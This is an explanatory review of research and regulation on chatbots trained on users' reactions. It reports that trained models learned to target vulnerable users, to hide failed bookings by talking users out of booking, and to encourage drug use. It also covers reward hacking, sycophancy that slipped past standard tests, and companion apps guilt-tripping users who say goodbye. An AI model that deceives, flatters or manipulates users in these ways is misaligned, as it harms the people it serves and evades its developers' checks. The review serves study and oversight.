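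In another version, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the model could tell the groups apart only by what users wrote afterward. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Training on reactions had thus taught it to use a person's replies during a conversation to decide whether to manipulate them. Its targeting was crude, since with groups of equal size, about a fifth of the harmful conversations (20 in every 95) were with people who would not reward the harmful behavior. This version also doesn't show that a model could identify vulnerable users from conversation alone if they made up only one in fifty users.

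### The safeguards that failed

Harmful replies are often easy to recognise, so a developer might remove them before training, even if users liked them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard the harmful ones. Their four variants of this filter often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering made the model's deception harder to detect. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter let this through, although its instructions stated that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the open encouragement, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

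Meta's team had a related problem with real users. People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model gave low scores even to justified refusals. Filtering such examples out of its training data helped only marginally.

Another safeguard is to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Williams and colleagues tried this with up to 75% safety examples, and the therapy model still learned to encourage harmful habits. But it scored better on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

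The tests often missed the problem even without the added safety data. Many of the trained models scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with only 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Test questions contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. An auditor would have to test the model on conversations like those it was trained on, which outsiders seldom have.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. In one case, a man was three days off methamphetamine, and the model planned to tell him he needed a small dose to keep his job. One reason it gave was that agreeing with him would keep him coming back. This looks like intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since the model appears to plan around an objective. But the researchers used an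 extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

### Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had a good time whenever they did the harmful thing, so the percentages don't estimate how often real chatbots would behave this way. But Williams and colleagues argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones.

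That reply is fair, but a real developer would have far less information about the minority. Every simulated conversation received a score, whereas Meta's users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were vulnerable and reacted as often as everyone else, a million messages would receive about 20 hearts from them. Training might miss a pattern that faint, although a large company has many millions of messages to learn from.

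Simulated users may also have weaknesses that people lack. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that they tend to agree with an assistant's mistakes, and that training can exploit this, making the assistant better at winning the simulator's approval than at its task. The paper proposes training the simulator to behave more like real people. In most of the 2024 experiment, Llama-3-8B played both the user and the chatbot, so the chatbot may have partly learned how to please another copy of Llama.

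Results from simulation sometimes carry over to real users. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes UserRL, a system that trained an assistant on simulated users in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. Tests with real people confirmed the improvement. The survey also notes that real users are often vague where simulated ones cooperate. However, the tests measured skill at tasks, which may carry over to people more easily than a trick that depends on a simulator's quirks.

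Researchers still train assistants this way. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants rewarded directly by simulated users did better on checklists of what each task required than assistants rewarded by a separate judge. An assistant could do well on such a checklist and still flatter a few susceptible users.

In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, training on human feedback led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding answers. This is the best evidence from human subjects that Williams and colleagues cite. They think users would be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a chatbot can learn about the user it is talking to but usually has no information about the rater.

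### Return visits and hearts from real users

A company had used real users' reactions as a reward before the simulated experiment. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the makers of the companion app Chai tried to make users talk for longer and come back more often. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an early open model that they had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

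For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a small reward model chose one. The chatbot's weights did not change. The Chai team tested three reward models, each on a separate group of new users, and gave another group no reward model. The first model predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for another, and the third whether both would happen.

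| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, and all the changes are relative. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on the thirtieth day, a 30% increase would make it 13. The reward that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so a long conversation is not a reliable sign that the user wants another. Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave the top rating to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model that predicted top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length.

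The Chai study is good evidence that rewarding reactions changes what real people do, even when the system can only choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway. It is not evidence of manipulation, because the team did not measure whether the chosen replies were honest or whether users were better off, and a more entertaining story would also bring people back. The paper is also a rough draft, with X in place of some numbers.

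Meta's team did change its model's weights, training a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on three rewards at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. It chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant in their second week. In a live trial, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than one trained without that reward, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. Because hearts are rare, the larger increase amounts to roughly one extra heart per 3,500 messages.

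The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When trained too hard to earn positive reactions, the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because users often give a heart as they say goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It is much less harmful than encouraging a gambler to steal, but it shows that real reactions can also teach a model behavior its developers didn't want.

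The team's main remedy, balancing the three rewards, limited the damage but did not remove it. The model lost little helpfulness with the smaller weight on hearts and more with the larger one. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. Average scores would also show little sign of a model treating one user in fifty badly.

### Ratings now and regret later

Users usually rate a reply before they know its consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. It used a language model to search for cases in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, or in which the person had left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some of these, Claude wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner.

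Such conversations received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having already acted against their own values, often with regret. For example, someone might have sent a message Claude wrote and felt afterwards that "it wasn't me". These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

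The contrast supports using reflective ratings, which users would give after seeing the consequences. For example, the photo-editing company could ask its customers a month later whether the advice about the torn photo had been right. Sharma and colleagues' result is a reason to try this, but they didn't test it. Fewer people would answer after a month, and it would be harder to tell which reply had led to a good or bad rating. Delay alone isn't enough either. Chai's thirty-day figure is a long-term measure, but people can return to an app out of habit or loneliness and still think it has done them no good.

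Reflection also fails when a user has not noticed the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, people who had apparently adopted a false belief during the conversation gave more thumbs up than average, presumably because they still believed it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable replies were in three public collections of human preferences, two of which developers often use or consult. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The two replies were equally agreeable in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was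 appropriate, so these results don't show that people generally reward flattery.

When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. HH-RLHF is one of the two datasets that Williams and colleagues mixed in as a safeguard. HH-RLHF's mild preference for agreement may partly explain why it helped so little, although the other dataset did not do much better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it does not reward agreement where a correction is needed. The differences between the datasets make it plausible that these changes would help, but comparing existing data cannot show how a model trained on rebalanced data would behave.

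### Penalising changes in preference

If a system can change what users want, even their considered ratings may reward it for the change. Micah Carroll and others proposed a remedy for recommender systems in 2022. The developer estimates how a system would shift people's preferences and subtracts a penalty for the shift. In its simplest form, the system's score becomes

rating − λ × estimated shift,

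where λ is a number that sets how heavily the shift counts. Suppose a chatbot could earn a rating of 0.74 by gradually making someone keener on gambling, or 0.60 by leaving her preferences alone. If the first course shifts her preferences by 0.5 on some scale, any λ above 0.28 makes the second score higher.

Carroll and others tested their method on simulated users of recommender systems, not on real people in open conversation. To apply it to a chatbot, a developer would need to know what the user would have wanted without the chatbot. The method would also penalize a helpline for making a smoker want to quit, unless someone decided which changes were good. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal of this kind is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

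### Training for warmth

A developer can also train for a quality that users like without using their reactions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with more empathy and reassurance but the same facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write in that style and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

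The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a mistaken belief. In the article's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the mistake, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

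To check that warmth was responsible for the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models made about as many errors as before, or fewer. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. This suggests that training had mostly changed how they answered people rather than what they could do. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten warm replies with the originals, so the rewriting may have introduced mistakes of its own.

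None of these models learned from users' reactions, so the study does not show that rewarding reactions makes a chatbot less accurate. But in Meta's experiment, rewarding hearts produced a more positive tone, and in this study, training for warmth produced more errors. A company that rewarded hearts could plausibly get both effects, and the extra errors would affect sad users most. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests that such trade-offs also occur in commercial products.

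Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding accuracy together with warmth, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They did not test either idea. The second would at least give the model examples that are rare in ordinary conversation, where people who want to be kind often soften the truth.

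## What deployed products do with users' reactions

Companion apps let people talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. A user's goodbye is an unusually clear signal that the session is about to end.

### Companion apps and the goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones, so they come mostly from the most engaged users.

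The researchers then audited six apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them read the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes. The chatbots used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and 31% with Flourish included. An earlier version of the study reported 43%.

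The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a message taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes. They received extra pay for staying, but did not know this beforehand.

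In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with a fictional company's app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
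| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims that it will suffer if the user goes | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

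All five messages kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective one said that Jessie wanted to tell the user one more thing. According to the article's abstract, such messages increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is so high because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell, and the gain in time was only 82 seconds.

Part of that gain may have come from giving users something to answer, which the neutral farewell didn't do. A chatbot that asked whether the user wanted to save a recipe before leaving might also have received a reply. The experiment didn't include a harmless question like this for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of keeping the conversation open.

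Statistical analysis linked the hint about one more thing to curiosity, and all five messages to anger. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt made no detectable difference. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. One person, whose chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

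In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. An app can therefore delay a user's exit without a long relationship, although both durations are short compared with months of daily use.

The risk to the company depended on the tactic. When the chatbot acted out restraining the user or claimed to suffer, people were much more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved a lawsuit. Hinting at one more thing kept people longest and had no significant effect on any of these reactions. Customers' anger would therefore discourage companies from using the first two tactics, but not the most effective one.

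De Freitas said in an interview that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*). His own data are a little more encouraging, since participants rated all five messages, including the hint, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A later summary of the research, also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

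These experiments show that a message triggered by a goodbye can prolong use, but not that anyone designed or trained the apps to send such messages. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, and point out that the tactics appeared after only four exchanges and never on Flourish. But a language model that has learned from romantic fiction might play a clingy lover without being instructed to, and users created many of the characters on these apps. Chai's makers had published a method for choosing replies that bring people back, yet Chai had the lowest rate of these tactics among the five commercial apps, though the company may have changed its method since 2023. A company may also have noticed that clingy characters lengthen sessions and decided to leave them as they were. Only the companies' internal records could establish which of these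 happened.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described how it trained one widely used product, ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

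OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

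A small added reward can have this effect if two replies have similar scores without it. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted thumbs up, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, training favours the honest reply. If thumbs up count for a share w of the total, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.25. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

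Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the sets used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. They seemed to like it, but a model trained to earn thumbs up will tend to do well on a test that counts thumbs up, so this test was likely to repeat the mistake in the training. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

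After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its earlier account, OpenAI said it was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either account that it would stop using ratings as a training signal, and in the second it said they were often useful.

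The case supports what experiments with simulated users suggested in 2024, that rewarding approval can teach a model to please people at their expense and that ordinary tests can miss it. The evidence is weaker on how much of the damage came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without that reward. The accounts also do not suggest that the company wanted a flattering model.

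### What conversation logs contain

The change in GPT-4o was easy to notice because it was sudden and affected all users. Researchers have to look for rarer or slower effects in conversation records.

Besides the conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues used automatic classifiers to examine 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for the same risk of distorted beliefs, judgements and actions, which they call "disempowerment potential". A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

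The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions, for example that colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude agreed too emphatically. The users then built on that agreement and asked for more, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew over time.

The classifiers measured risk from single conversations, which rarely showed what happened next. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief, and some of these people had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of it. Most expressed no regret. Among conversations that users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell if this was because the models had changed or because people had become more willing to confide in them or to rate such conversations.

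Because users tended to rate these conversations highly, the team also tested whether a reward model of the kind used in training would favour disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained this one to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general, so the reward model did not make the problem worse, but it would not have corrected it either.

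Anthropic took a further sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and studied those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position and praise ideas only as much as they deserved. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic prepared training data on guidance for the newer Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. This is evidence that developers can reduce sycophancy when they try, although Anthropic was evaluating its own models.

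Outside researchers have to rely on logs that users give them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely, by the paper's measure, to do the same within the next three messages, and also more likely to claim sentience.

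Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, even when the researchers controlled for how far into the conversation the message came. Affection may keep people talking, or people who intend to talk for a long time may be more affectionate. Everyone in the sample had reported harm or had a relative who did, so the logs can't show how common such conversations are, and the same behaviour might be just as frequent among users who came to no harm.

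Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, tried to describe the choice step of the loop directly. They sorted users' messages into five kinds, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress and requests for help. They sorted chatbots' replies into seven kinds, such as advice, sympathy, follow-up questions and pushback. They then estimated π(a | s), the probability that a chatbot gives a reply of kind a to a message of kind s. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward that would explain the chatbot's behaviour. The result describes what a chatbot tends to do, but the researchers say it does not reveal what the company trained it for.

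When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 offered advice or practical help 25 percentage points more often than characters on Character.AI and 30 points more often than Replika, which tended to ask questions and offer warmth. The GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study in which 110 people returned weekly and the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. Over the four weeks of the study, it asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions. When the distress was internal, it increasingly set limits or referred users to outside help instead of challenging what they said.

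Those changes could be good or bad for the user. A referral may be what someone needs, but a chatbot that asks fewer questions is less likely to find out whether they need one. The comparison between products is rough, because the Replika and Character.AI logs came from volunteers who chose what to share. The program that labelled the replies missed about two-thirds of those that pushed back, set a limit or made a referral, so all three chatbots probably did these things more often than it counted.

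### Watching users in order to protect them

Companies also look for distress so they can respond to it. According to Moore and colleagues, OpenAI described changes in August 2025 that would direct people to crisis lines and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicated a risk of physical harm. That September, the company said it would also route some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which it expected to handle them better. eWeek's *ChatGPT's New Age Detection System Includes 'Selfie' Verification* reports that the system can notify parents who link their account to a teenager's if it detects acute distress.

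Moore and colleagues' logs give some idea of how accurate automatic detection is. Their program flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers read them all and agreed with 69 (85%). For violent thoughts, they agreed with only 82 of 133 flags (62%). Misses are harder to count because nobody read all the unflagged messages, and people often use euphemisms for suicide.

False alarms become a larger problem when few users are in danger. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. If a detector caught 90% of those conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then in 300,000 conversations it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 2,990, so more than three in four alarms would be false. False alarms do little harm if the chatbot only adds a helpline number, but they do much more if a human reviewer reads the conversation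 or a parent is alerted, because a teenager who was quoting a song may then have to explain it.

Detection also helps only if the response is good. In the logs of people who had reported harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, but encouraged self-harm or made it easier after about 10%. These messages were often plainly worded ("I don't want to be here anymore"), so better detection alone would not have prevented all the bad replies.

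ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18 to apply stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says that the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use, and the age the user has given. Most of these signals build up over weeks, so age prediction is closer to static personalisation than to live adaptation.

ChatGPT's age-classification system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a leaked figure in a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarises in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* notes that at ChatGPT's scale, this means millions of young people. The error mattered more than usual because OpenAI planned to let adults generate erotic text, a plan its advisory board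 had unanimously opposed.

ChatGPT's age prediction can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who were put in the version for teenagers and resented having to hand over more personal information to get out of it. They can prove their age to an outside firm, Persona, with a selfie or an official document. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes these within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. That answers part of the complaint, but someone who discusses private matters with a chatbot may not want any firm to connect the account with a face.

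If OpenAI treated more doubtful cases as minors, it would mistake fewer teenagers for adults but more adults for minors. The rate of one error is therefore hard to assess without the other, and the reports don't include the rate at which adults are misclassified.

Companies could also use the information from protective monitoring for other purposes. A detector that identifies people in despair would be as useful to a seller of miracle cures as to a crisis line. Banning all detection would prevent that misuse but would also stop chatbots from noticing when users need help, so limiting what companies may do with the results is the more promising safeguard.

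### Voices, call centres and advertising

Some commercial products respond to tone of voice as well as words. In 2024 Hume AI released what it calls an Empathic Voice Interface, which analyses the pitch and rhythm of a person's speech and uses them in choosing the wording and tone of its reply. A developer can build it into a product for health, customer service or sales, so its objective depends on the developer.

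Call centres used emotion analytics before language models became common. Cogito's software analyses calls as they happen and prompts the human agent to slow down, for example, or show more empathy. These prompts rely on the software's guesses, and the agent still decides what to say. Other systems analyse recordings afterwards. Budapest Bank used one to decide which unhappy customers to call back. All of these products are affected by how weakly voices are linked to feelings, though one that only detects an agent talking over a customer doesn't need to guess at emotions.

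Advertising based on conversations is also established practice. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services, starting that December in most countries. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects for this. This is static personalisation, even though the information comes from a live conversation.

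OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and match them to the current conversation. They would be clearly labelled and appear below the answers. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers. If so, a user who asks about insomnia might see an advertisement for a mattress, but the reply would not be written to sell one, and the user could tell the two apart.

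Neither company described an assistant that senses a user's hesitation and changes its sales pitch to overcome it, which is the practice Rosenberg warns about. A patent that Amazon obtained in 2018 comes closer. It describes a voice assistant that could infer from a user's speech that she was ill or sad, and choose an advertisement accordingly. In its example, a woman with a cough gets an offer of cough drops. Companies patent many ideas they never use, so the patent shows that Amazon's engineers had thought of the method, but it is poor evidence that Amazon has used it on customers.

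## European Union law on manipulation and emotion recognition

No European Union law specifically regulates live adaptation. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that manipulate people in seriously harmful ways and has separate rules for systems that infer emotions from a person's face, voice or movements. Older laws on personal data and unfair selling also apply, and they often matter more than the AI Act for an ordinary sales chatbot.

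The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally. A firm that develops and sells an AI sales assistant is its provider, and a shop that runs the assistant on its website is a deployer. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use the system's output in the EU.

The rules take effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

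| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, on exploiting vulnerable people, and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for emotion recognition as a high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |

### The ban on harmful manipulation

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions:

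1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she would not otherwise have decided.
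4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the ban means.

Subliminal techniques are those people cannot consciously perceive, such as an image that flashes by too quickly, and they matter little for a text chatbot. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, such as a discount deadline that does not exist. The Act does not define purposefully manipulative techniques, but the European Commission interprets them as techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting mental biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation.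 The Commission adds that AI systems can make manipulation more effective because they adapt to individuals. Adaptation can therefore make a case of manipulation worse, but it is not itself a prohibited technique.

Like Susser and colleagues, the Commission associates manipulation mainly with hidden influence. But the ban also covers influence that people notice and still cannot resist, so it could apply to a chatbot's guilt trip even if the user recognised the tactic.

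The manipulation does not have to be intentional. According to the European Commission, a system can learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data or because they score highly in training on human feedback. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on learning from training data. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider took appropriate steps to prevent any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

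The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings would probably meet all four conditions if a company released it. It learned to encourage drug use, and a person who followed its advice could suffer serious physical harm. The company might argue that the behaviour was incidental and that it had tested the model before release. But the published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem, so the outcome could depend on whether relying on them was an appropriate precaution. The guidelines recommend prior testing and adherence to industry standards, but they don't specify which tests are enough.

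To show that a system distorts behaviour, an authority needs evidence that its technique is likely to do so, not proof that it already has. The authority would normally assess the effect on the average member of the affected group, a test based on consumer law. This test works better for a countdown shown to every visitor than for a conversation that differs for each user. The Commission therefore accepts that authorities may consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalised. They would then need records of individual conversations, which usually only the company and the user have.

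### How much harm is significant

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. Bruises or temporary discomfort normally do not count as significant. The provider or deployer must also have been able to foresee the harm. The ban does not apply if a user becomes depressed because of events in her life that the company could not have known about.

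The Commission discusses companion apps on both sides of the threshold. As an example of psychological harm, it describes an app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. Elsewhere it describes an app designed to seem human that responds to emotions to keep users engaged. This app is outside the ban if it does nothing else manipulative that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

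These two apps could look much alike at release. The difference might appear only in how users are doing months later, and an authority would still have to show that the app had contributed to their condition. The clingy replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested raise the same difficulty. They delayed people by less than 90 seconds on average, which is hardly significant harm. The Commission accepts that brief effects can matter if they are frequent, so a case would probably need evidence about people who received such replies day after day.

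Small financial losses to many people may not add up to the harm that the AI Act's ban requires. Suppose the photo-editing company's chatbot uses a false deadline to sell its $12 monthly subscription, and 100,000 customers who don't need the software keep it for a year. Each loses $144, for a total of $14.4 million. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case. On that reading, the ban would not cover the scheme for most customers, however much the company earned from it.

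The European Commission also says that a system is persuasive if it analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to improve support. A system is manipulative if it secretly infers their emotions to offer products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This second system is close to what Rosenberg warns about, but it might still be legal under Article 5(1)(a), which bans manipulation only if it also meets the condition of significant harm. The legality of many manipulative commercial systems therefore depends on whether they meet that condition.

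### Exploiting age, disability or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances. The same requirements of material distortion and significant harm apply, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique or impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision.

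One of the European Commission's examples is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and preferences, then creates unpredictable rewards that encourage the child to play compulsively. Another is a chatbot that is meant to support people with mental disabilities but exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. The Commission thinks harm that would be acceptable for most adults can be significant for these groups, especially children.

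The social and economic circumstances covered by Article 5(1)(b) include extreme poverty and can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. They do not include loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting loneliness may still violate Article 5(1)(a), but an authority would have to identify a prohibited technique and show that it impaired the person's decision. A companion app that exploits a lonely 15-year-old could violate Article 5(1)(b) because of the user's age, but if the user were 40, an authority would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

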